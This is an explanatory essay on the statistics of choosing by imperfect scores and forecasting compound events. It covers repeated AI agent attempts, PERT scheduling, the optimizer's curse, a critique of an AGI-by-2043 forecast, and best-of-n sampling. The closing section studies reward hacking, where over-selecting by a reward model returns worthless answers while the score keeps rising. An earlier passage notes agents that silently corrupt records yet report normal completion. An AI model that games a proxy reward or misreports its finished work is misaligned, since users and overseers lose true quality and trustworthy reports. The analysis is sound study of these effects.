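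Each attempt at a Thinkingbox task began with a fresh copy of the records, but a business usually cannot undo everything an agent has done before asking it to try again. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 43% had left an unintended change in the records. In 67%, the agent had changed something and finished normally, with no error message from its last tool. A customer might not notice such a failure, and a second attempt would start from incorrect records. The share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts therefore overstates what retrying would achieve in a business.

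Further training can improve a model's consistency without making many more tasks solvable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on similar tasks with a reward for success, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, they found no clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20. They interpret this to mean that the training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. A user who makes one attempt would notice the improvement, but one who can make twenty and check them all would gain little.

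When a single attempt takes hours or costs a lot, testers may be able to run only about ten. Suppose an AI agent has to break into a simulated company network and reaches the final goal in three of ten attempts. This proves the agent can do it, but its success probability remains very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@5 anywhere from 29% to over 99%. If none of the ten attempts had succeeded, the success probability could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that probability would fail all ten attempts in about one test in twenty.

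If the success probability is really 30% and every attempt starts afresh, nine attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The same calculation could be badly wrong for a real network. A failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then close the gap the agent was using, making later attempts less likely to succeed. It might also give the agent a password that makes the next attempt easier. Ten attempts at one simulated network also give little information about other networks, because all ten share whatever makes that network easy or difficult.

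## Forecasting the first and the last of several events

The same distinction between needing one success and needing all of them matters when people forecast dates and costs. A project that requires ten parts is finished when the last part is, so its completion date is the maximum of the parts' dates. A technology that could come from any of several laboratories arrives when the first one succeeds, so its arrival date is the minimum of the laboratories' dates. Forecasters often start with a good estimate for each part or laboratory and then combine the estimates wrongly.

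### When the last task finishes

*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2009) describes a software project in which ten teams develop ten subroutines in parallel. Each team's manager expects to need between three and nine months, and says six when the boss demands a single number. The boss then announces that the software will be ready in six months.

If the durations are independent and each team has an even chance of finishing within six months, all ten do so with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The expected finish depends on the full distribution. If every duration between three and nine months is equally likely, the expected maximum of ten lies 10/11 of the way up the range:

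$$3 + 6\times\frac{10}{11} \approx 8.5 \text{ months}.$$

The project has a 16% chance of finishing within eight months. A boss who wants to be 90% sure of meeting a promised date should choose one 8.9 months away.

Savage's managers say only that they are confident of a range of three to nine months, and one of his illustrations shows a project that takes 10.4 months. If each duration is normally distributed and falls within that range 90% of the time, the expected finish barely changes, to 8.8 months, but the chance that at least one duration exceeds nine months rises from zero to 40%.

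If the ten tasks ran in sequence, the averages would correctly add up to 60 months, because an early finish on one task would make up for a late finish on another. When the tasks run in parallel, a team that finishes early waits for the others. Each of the ten managers gave a correct average, yet Savage expects the boss to blame them for bad forecasts. If they each quoted 8.5 months instead, the total for ten tasks in sequence would be about 25 months too high, so the person who combines the estimates has to make the correction.

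A shared cause, such as a specification that is easy or difficult for every team, reduces the delay. With normal durations and a correlation of 0.5, all ten tasks finish within their average time in 1 case in 11.

A fixed limit can cause the same kind of error with only one uncertain quantity. Savage's other boss builds a production line for 100,000 microchips a year because average demand is 100,000, and projects a profit of 10 million dollars. Sales are the smaller of demand and capacity. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000, average sales are only 87,500, and the projected profit is the highest possible.

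### Networks of tasks

The US Navy introduced the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) in the late 1950s to plan its Polaris missiles. PERT represents a project as a network in which some tasks cannot start until others have finished. Planners estimated an average duration for each task, added up the averages along every path through the network, and took the longest total as the expected length of the project. This method underestimates the expected length whenever another path might turn out to be longer, because the expected maximum of the path lengths is then higher than the largest of their expected values.

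Clark, one of the developers of PERT, published a correction in 1961 in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*. For two normal path lengths with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $r$, the expected maximum is

$$E[\max] = \mu_1\Phi(d) + \mu_2\Phi(-d) + a\,\varphi(d), \qquad a=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \quad d=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{a}.$$

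Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ is its density. The first path is longer with probability $\Phi(d)$, so the first two terms weight each average by the chance that its path determines the finish. The last term is needed because the path that turns out to be longer has usually exceeded its own average.

Suppose the two paths are independent, each has a standard deviation of 2 months, and one averages 12 months. PERT gives 12 months in every row of this table.

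| Average of the second path | Expected length of the project |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.1 months |
| 10 months | 12.4 months |
| 6 months | 12.02 months |

The error therefore comes almost entirely from paths that are nearly as long as the longest. For more than two paths, Clark treats the length of the longer of the first two as normally distributed, combines it with the third, and repeats the step for each remaining path. This approximation is good in simple cases. For three standard normal draws, it gives an expected maximum of 0.848, and the true value is 0.846.

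In a 1964 analysis of PERT's assumptions, MacCrimmon and Ryavec concluded that its average is always biased towards an early finish, while its standard deviation can err in either direction. Planners can avoid both errors with a simulation that draws a duration for every task, finds the longest path and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation also shows how often each path is the longest, so a manager can see which other tasks deserve attention. It does not correct overly optimistic estimates for single tasks, which are a separate and common reason for late projects.

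### When the first route succeeds

Suppose three research groups pursue different routes to the same technology, and each route has an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 30 years. The average wait for the first success is 30 years divided by the number of routes, or 10 years. The chance of at least one success within 10 years is 63%, compared with 28% for a single route.

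When routes have different average waits, their rates add, where a route's rate is one divided by its average wait. Averages of 20, 30 and 60 years give rates of 1/20, 1/30 and 1/60, which add up to 1/10, so the first success again takes 10 years on average. The fastest route succeeds first only half the time, and a forecaster who considered it alone would predict 20 years.

Dividing the wait by three is correct only if each route could succeed tomorrow. Suppose instead that each needs exactly 20 years of preparation, followed by an exponential wait averaging 10 years. Each route still averages 30 years, but the first success now takes $20 + 10/3$, or about 23 years, on average.

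The average is still 23.3 years if the 20 years are the average wait for something that all three routes need, such as a new material or a change in the law. Having three routes instead of one then saves less than 7 years, compared with 20 when they were independent. A fourth route would reduce the average only to 22.5 years, while halving the wait for the shared requirement would reduce it to 13.3.

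A shared obstacle matters even more if it might be permanent. If each of the three routes has an independent 20% chance of being impossible, all three are impossible in only 0.8% of cases. If there is instead a 20% chance that a single physical limit rules out all three, they're all impossible in 20% of cases, and adding more routes of the same kind wouldn't help.

The routes may also share an unknown difficulty. Suppose the average wait is either 10 years for every route or 50 years for every route, with equal chance. The overall average is still 30 years, and the first of three successes still takes 10 years on average. But ten years without a success would be evidence that the problem is hard, and the expected further wait would rise to nearly 16 years. In the first example, where the forecaster knew that every route averaged 30 years, it would have stayed at 10. Repeatedly moving a forecast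 to a later date may therefore be a reasonable response to what has happened.

### The cheapest way to comply

Forecasting the lowest of several costs also requires knowing when people learn those costs. Suppose five technologies could remove a pollutant, and their costs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A firm that learns all five costs before choosing pays about 77 on average. A firm that must commit beforehand pays 100 on average, because it cannot tell which technology will be cheapest. An official who correctly estimates the average cost of one technology at 100 will therefore overestimate the cost of a rule requiring the pollutant's removal, but only if firms can compare the technologies before choosing.

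This suggests that official forecasts of the cost of regulation should tend to be too high, especially when the rules let firms decide how to comply. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

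Much of that difference has another explanation. Total cost is the cost per unit of reduction multiplied by the amount of reduction. For rules from the two main US agencies for the environment and workplace safety, estimates of unit cost were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were too low about as often as too high. The totals were too high largely because the rules reduced pollution or danger less than the agencies had expected. Some firms did not comply, and the agencies had misjudged how much pollution or danger there would have been without the rule. A rule that costs less for this reason also brings fewer benefits.

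Estimates of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. This supports the explanation based on minimums, because such rules let each firm look for its own cheapest solution. Harrington and his co-authors also point to unexpected innovation, which can give firms another option. But innovation can also make the method that officials had in mind cheaper, which would lower costs even if firms had no choice.

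The US market in sulphur dioxide permits shows how hard it is to separate the causes of lower spending. Power stations could fit equipment to clean their smoke, burn coal with less sulphur or buy permits, and they spent much less than early forecasts had suggested. But railway deregulation had also made it cheaper to transport low-sulphur coal from the western states, and no official could credit that saving to the permit market.

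Other explanations are that officials prefer cautious estimates, that the industries supplying the data benefit from high figures, and that agencies sometimes weaken a rule after estimating its cost. Agencies are also more likely to adopt a rule whose cost they have underestimated, which creates a bias in the other direction. Later case studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency also tended to find overestimation, but they covered few rules and had limited data on what firms had spent. A forecaster should therefore ask how many real alternatives firms will have, rather than lower every official estimate by the 23% in the example.

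### Judging "all of them" and "at least one"

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, tested whether people can judge such combinations when the probabilities are known. Participants chose which of two events to bet on. The events included these three:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
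| Drawing a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Participants replaced each marble before the next draw. Most preferred the first event to the second and the second to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order.

Tversky and Kahneman later explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. Starting from 90% makes seven successes in a row seem too likely, and starting from 10% makes at least one success in seven tries seem too unlikely. These choices show the direction of the error better than its size, because the probabilities differ by only two percentage points and a wrong choice barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who makes the same error outside the laboratory will be too confident that all ten subroutines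 will be ready and too doubtful that any of several research routes will succeed.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that people intuitively underestimate the effect of many requirements on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" because expensive or uneven systems would not qualify. They set the cost limit at $25 per hour of human-equivalent work, including any robot body.

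They list ten necessary steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. They also estimate these probabilities for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than 25 dollars an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Good, cheap robots are widely available | 60% | 90% |
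| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 95% |
| A depression does not prevent it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Most of these numbers look moderate on their own. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would give the same 0.4%, and each step would need a 79% chance to bring the total to even 10%.

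The lowest probability is for the running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations per second. Matching that on 2023 chips would cost about a million dollars an hour, so the cost has to fall about 40,000-fold. They expect better hardware to cut it by at most a factor of about a hundred, so the rest of the reduction has to come from software that needs much less computation than a brain.

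Their second step concerns skills that people learn by trial and error. An AI cook that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, needs as long as a human cook. If AGI had to learn complex jobs at human speed, it would need twenty to thirty years of training and would miss the deadline even if the algorithms were ready.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 38% chance that none of the last five events in their forecast prevents transformative AGI by 2043, which leaves a 62% chance that at least one does. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe conflict, most likely over Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips, and a 75% chance that such a conflict would delay AGI past 2043. They add that there is a 63% chance of at least one of five different once-a-century events happening within twenty years.

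### Whether the ten probabilities can be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss both conditions and concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. They give the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance of surviving the sixth.

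Critics replied that some of the steps are unnecessary. For example, an AI system could hire people to do physical work, and so have great influence without robots. Sanders answered that paying someone to do a job does not automate it. This is right under the contest's definition, but less relevant to someone worried about how powerful AI might become. Removing the robot step raises the total only to 0.7%.

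Algorithms and computing power are harder to treat as separate steps, because each can partly replace the other. A method that seems hopeless with today's chips might work with a million times as much computation, and a better method might need far less. The arrival of "suitable algorithms" is therefore a clear event only once someone has specified how much computing power is available.

Another objection is that the list includes shocks that could slow progress but none that could speed it up. A war might destroy chip factories, but an arms race might bring enormous government spending on AI. Sanders accepted that they had not assigned any probability to accelerating events, and that doing so would give much higher numbers. This concession is serious because it means the 0.4% leaves out part of the probability it is supposed to measure.

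The most important disagreement is about whether the probabilities are properly conditional. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is easy, with a 90% probability for every step, or hard, with a 25% probability for every step. Someone who doesn't know which is true gives each step 57.5% when considering it alone, and multiplying ten such numbers gives 0.4%. The correct answer is

$$\tfrac12\times 0.9^{10} + \tfrac12\times 0.25^{10} \approx 17\%.$$

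The first success is evidence that progress is easy, so the forecast should then give the second step a 76% chance and, after nine successes, the tenth about 90%. Because the steps share a common factor, success on all ten is more than forty times as likely as simple multiplication would give.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for such links in some places. They gave a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of generating enough electricity, which would multiply to 29%. But both depend on how much computation AGI needs, so they considered seven possible amounts and estimated the two chances together for each, which gave the 46% in the table. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because a country close to AGI might alarm its rivals and its own workers.

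In other places the adjustment seems too small. One critic pointed out that if the world had greatly expanded chip production, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share, and a war there would do less damage to AI. Sanders agreed that their estimate might be too closely tied to where factories were at the time. Another critic questioned the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sanders said that lowering it by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost step, which would still leave the total below 1%.

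In defence of their method, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to the 41% estimate for 2100, which shows that ten steps need not lead to a tiny probability. They also invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and find it hard to get far above 10% themselves. Doubling the probability of every software and hardware step, up to a maximum of 100%, and removing deliberate delays by people or AI gives only 14%, so moderate changes to single steps don't overturn the result. But the example with easy and hard worlds shows that someone could reach 17% without changing the average probability of any step, so it remains unclear whether the probabilities of later steps took enough account of the earlier steps succeeding.

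### The steps in 2026

In 2023, some critics already gave two of the steps a probability of 100%. They argued that language models learn in months what people take decades to learn, and that renting 32 chips at $0.87 an hour each would cost about $28 an hour. Sanders found both claims overconfident. He replied that learning some things quickly does not prove that AGI will learn everything quickly, and that self-driving cars were taking far longer than teenagers to learn to drive. The cost argument also assumes that 32 chips would be enough, which was the point in dispute.

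Like the running-cost step, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that her estimates were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that her estimates fit the progress since 2020 well, and that even 2043, the median date in an updated version from 2023, now feels late. The retrospective uses a looser definition of AGI that doesn't require cheap robots or worldwide deployment, so it weakens the case for the 16% more than the case for the later steps.

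Reliability at ordinary work is less advanced. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), models still struggle with complex tasks in the real world. Researchers test them with simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. The review lists the difference between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. On the office tasks described earlier, even the most consistent model succeeded in all 20 attempts on fewer than half of the tasks.

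A reader who now gave each of the first three steps a 90% probability, and left the other seven unchanged, would get 7.6% for transformative AGI by 2043. That is about twenty times the original estimate, though still below the judges' range. The other seven probabilities should change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially reduce the five risks of derailment, because a war or depression that comes afterwards cannot delay it. Halving those risks raises the estimate to about 13%, with robots, chips and electricity still at their original probabilities.

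## Choosing by an imperfect score

Even when a careful forecaster's errors tend to cancel out across many estimates, the option with the most favourable estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, because a high estimate can come from a lucky error as well as from a good option. This problem affects an employer who hires the applicant with the best interview score, and a company that generates fifty answers from an AI model and returns the one with the highest automatic rating. Both care about the true value of their options but see only a proxy score, the measurable estimate used to rank them.

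### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They define an option's true value as the estimate an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. Suppose three investments each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, standard normal error. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an investor who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten such investments, the average disappointment is 1.54.

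The true values need not be equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any true values, provided the estimate of each option is right on average. Let $V_i$ be the estimate and $\mu_i$ the true value of option $i$. If $w$ is the option with the highest estimate and $b$ is the one that is truly best, then

$$V_w-\mu_w \;\ge\; V_w-\mu_b \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b.$$

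The first inequality holds because $\mu_b$ is at least $\mu_w$, and the second because $V_w$ is at least $V_b$. The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so $V_b-\mu_b$ averages zero. The disappointment, $V_w-\mu_w$, therefore averages at least zero.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to score highest without a lucky error. This table shows three options with equally spaced true values and the same standard normal errors.

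| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrects their 2006 paper. The original simulation contained a mistake and gave only 0.22 for a distance of 1, so readers who rely on the 2006 figures will underestimate the problem.

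Disappointment does not imply a bad decision. When all three options are worth the same, disappointment is largest, but no other choice would have been better. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. He and two colleagues had studied the same bias in plans that involve many separate choices between two options. The bias in each choice may be small, but it is always upward, so it adds up. If a planner makes a thousand choices between two equally good options, with standard normal errors, each winning estimate is too high by 0.56 on average, and the planner overestimates the plan's total value by about 560.

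Errors that the estimates share bias the winning estimate less than independent errors do. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, so the winning estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winning estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one oil field that all use the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess makes all the plans look better than they are, or all of them look worse, but has little effect on which one wins.

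The winner's curse is a related problem in auctions, and it arises without anyone comparing the bidders' estimates. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bid often comes from the builder who has underestimated the cost most, and that builder may lose money on the job.

### When true values and errors vary equally

In the first example, choosing by score gained nothing because all the options were equally good. Usually the options differ, and a high score then reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the true value $T$ and the error $E$ are independent standard normal variables, and the chooser sees only the score $S = T+E$. The variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 scores therefore averages $\sqrt2 \times 2.51$, or 3.55.

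The true value of the winner follows from symmetry. $T$ and $E$ have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum has no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. Together they make up $S$, so each has an expected value of $S/2$:

$$E[T \mid S] = E[E \mid S] = \frac S2.$$

The winner is therefore worth 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 is error.

| Options | Average highest score | Average true value of that option | Average best true value |
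|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the apparent gain is due to error no matter how many options there are, but the real gain keeps growing as options are added, and it is always 71% of what a chooser with perfect information would get. Better measurement also improves the result. If the errors had half the standard deviation, the winner among 100 options would be worth 2.24, nearly as much as the winner among 1,000 options with the original errors. An employer who has already interviewed many people may therefore gain more from a second interviewer than from more applicants.

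The symmetry argument works whenever true values and errors have the same distribution with a finite mean, even if that distribution is not normal or has heavy tails.

### Correcting the winning estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as evidence about the true value and combining it with what the chooser knew before. If true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected estimate is

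$$\hat v = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The prior is the distribution of the true values before anyone has seen an estimate. When the variances are equal, $\alpha$ is one half, so the correction reduces a winning score of 3.55 to 1.77, which is right on average.

The chooser doesn't have to allow for the number of options. The original estimates are right on average over repeated estimates of the same option, but the chooser knows only the estimate, not the option's true value. The corrected estimate is right on average over all the options that could have produced the same original estimate. The choice depends only on the estimates, which the correction has already taken into account, so choosing the highest corrected value introduces no new bias. More options make a high winning score more likely, and the correction subtracts more from a higher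 score.

All this depends on a good prior. Suppose the chooser believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is 1. Then $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the winning score of 3.55 becomes 2.84, which removes only 40% of the bias. A chooser who believes the standard deviation is 0.5 gets 0.71, which is as far below the correct estimate as 2.84 is above it. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, asked where the prior should come from, and one suspected that the method just replaces one set of doubtful estimates with another.

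The variance of the estimates across options should equal $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so a chooser who knows the size of the errors can subtract $\sigma^2$ to estimate $\tau^2$. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models based on this idea, as did Gelman's group. In the example with 100 options, where the correct $\alpha$ is 0.5, sampling variation would usually put the estimated $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.6. With only ten options, the estimate would be nearly useless.

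A simpler remedy is to measure the winner again. If the new error is independent of the old one, the second estimate averages 1.77 and needs no correction, because the choice did not depend on it. Re-measuring the top five and taking the highest new result is a second selection, which reintroduces a smaller bias.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal example, more options always help. This can fail if the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, because an extremely high score then nearly always comes from an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

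*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this with a simulated industry of 50 firms. Each firm's skill is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that never changes. In every period, the 10% of firms with the lowest performance close and new ones replace them. When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms rises throughout. When luck has a heavy tail, the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived 20.

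Their heavy-tailed luck follows Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds a large value $x$ with probability of about $1/(\pi x)$. Its density is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$, so a firm with performance $s$ is skilled with probability

$$\frac{1+s^2}{(1+s^2)+(1+(s-1)^2)}.$$

This probability is 67% at a performance of 1, peaks at 72% at about 1.6, and then falls to 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100. With standard normal luck, it would be 62% at a performance of 1 and above 99.9% at 10.

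The same calculation shows what happens to an investor who simply buys the best performer out of $n$ firms.

| Firms compared | Chance that the best performer is skilled, normal luck | The same chance, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 57% |
| 5 | 76% | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 61% |
| 100 | 94% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |

When luck is heavy-tailed, the investor should compare only five firms. The top performer among a thousand will have an extremely high result but is no more likely to be skilled than a firm picked at random. An investor with a larger list could still do well by choosing a firm with a performance near 1.6 and ignoring the highest results.

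The share of skilled firms declines only if luck lasts. When Denrell and colleagues gave every firm new luck in each period, the share rose throughout, even with the heavy tail. A firm that survives many periods has then passed many separate tests, and one stroke of luck is not enough to pass them all. This is another reason to measure a winner again.

Heavy tails in the true values are harmless. If a few start-ups are worth a thousand times as much as the rest, and the errors in valuing them are modest and normally distributed, then a start-up with an enormous estimate is nearly always very valuable.

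### Estimates of unequal reliability

Selection can also fail when all the errors are normal, if some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on the online introduction gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so choosing the highest label yields five fewer coins than the first box holds.

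Suppose a foundation is comparing 100 projects whose true values are standard normal. It has careful estimates of 50 of them, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and rough estimates of the other 50, with errors of standard deviation 3. The formula for $\alpha$ gives 0.8 for the careful estimates and 0.1 for the rough ones.

| | Best of the 50 careful estimates | Best of the 50 rough estimates |
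|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2.51 | 7.11 |
| Average true value | 2.01 | 0.71 |

A foundation that picks the option with the highest estimate nearly always picks one whose estimate is rough. It expects about 7.1 and gets about 0.7. If it multiplies each estimate by that estimate's $\alpha$ before comparing them, it nearly always picks an option with a careful estimate and gets about 2, nearly three times as much. In the earlier example, the same $\alpha$ applied to every option, so correcting the estimates only lowered expectations and left the order of the options unchanged.

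The rough estimates hurt the foundation if it doesn't correct for their errors. Choosing from only the 50 carefully estimated projects, it would have got 2.01 without any correction, so adding the 50 roughly estimated ones lowers its result by about 1.3. An extra option can't hurt someone who sees its true value without effort and may refuse it, but this foundation sees only a misleading estimate.

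A higher score can even mean a lower expected true value. If the foundation has lost its record of which studies were careful, a project with an estimate of 2 has an expected true value of 0.78, but one with an estimate of 4 has an expected true value of only 0.43. This happens because an estimate of 4 almost certainly comes from a rough study, while an estimate of 2 could easily come from a careful one.

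Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, apply this reasoning to people and companies. In some fields, early success makes later success more likely, as when a popular song gets more airtime and becomes more popular still. According to *A normative theory of luck*, which reviews the model, early luck can outweigh merit in such fields. The most extreme results tend to come from these fields, so the most successful people may have less ability on average than those just below them. A manager deciding whom to learn from should first ask how strongly early luck affects later success in that person's field.

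Someone who doesn't know how reliable the estimates are cannot correct them, and picking the option with the highest estimate can then be worse than picking at random. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and its estimate is always exactly right. A second option is worth 0.459, and its estimate is 0.51 90% of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to its true value. Picking the higher estimate selects the worse option 90% of the time and yields 0.463 on average, while picking at random yields 0.480.

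*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that never does worse on average than a random choice, as long as the estimates are independent, unbiased and between 0 and 1. For each option, the chooser tosses a coin whose probability of heads equals the estimate. The chooser picks at random among the options whose coins landed heads, or among all the options if none did. With $n$ options, the average result beats that of a random choice by at least $n/(n-1)$ times the variance of the true values.

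This safety means the rule can do worse than taking the higher estimate. If two options are worth 0.9 and 0.1 and both estimates are exact, the rule averages 0.82, while taking the higher estimate gives 0.9. The guarantee also requires independence. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that if later estimates and values may depend on earlier estimates, any rule that improves on a random choice in some cases does worse than a random choice in others.

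### Best-of-n sampling

AI developers often choose by an imperfect score when they want better answers from a language model without training it further. Best-of-n sampling has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and draws $n$ answers independently.
2. A reward model, which is usually a second AI model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, assigns each answer a score.
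3. The system picks the answer with the highest score.
4. The user sees that answer and none of the others.

If software can check an answer, for example by running a program against a complete set of tests, the score is the true value, and the system's chance of success is pass@k with $k = n$. Most questions have no such check, and the reward model's score is only a proxy for that value.

By that score, the chosen answer nearly always beats a fresh one. Imagine that the model generates one more answer after the selection. All $n+1$ answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score if there are no ties. The fresh answer comes top with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the chosen answer beats it with probability

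$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With 100 answers this is 99%, but it doesn't measure whether people would prefer the chosen answer. If true quality and error are normal with equal variance, as in the earlier example, the top-scoring of 100 answers is truly better than a fresh answer only about 92% of the time.

Researchers also measure how far the selection has moved the model's behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and an original distribution $Q$ over possible answers $y$, it is

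$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ is how many times more likely the answer $y$ has become. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the new distribution produces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as the new one concentrates on answers that used to be rare.

For best-of-n sampling, the calculation is easiest with score percentiles. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The chosen answer has the highest of $n$ such percentiles, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and

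$$D = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the average of $\ln u$ under this density, which is $-1/n$. Real answers are distinct texts, and the same text may come up more than once. This can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 1.40 for ten answers, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand.

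The density $nu^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, so best-of-n sampling cannot make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. Suppose a harmful answer has a one in a million chance per draw and the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. A system that picks from 100 answers still has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning it. This limit is useful when $n$ is small but gives little protection when $n$ is very large.

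### Too many samples

A score that is wrong about very few answers can still ruin the selection if those few get the highest scores. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about nearly all answers, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. One answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores above everything else. The chosen answer is good only if none of the $n$ draws is of this kind, so its average true value is

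$$0.9999^n\times\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Answers drawn | Average true value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |

The best number of answers to choose from is about 100. Beyond that, the chance of including a worthless answer grows faster than the best of the good ones improves. The score of the chosen answer keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score would not notice the decline in quality.

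In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such over-selection by using one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and training other reward models on its preferences. A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that as $n$ grows, the average true reward always rises, always falls, or has a single turning point.

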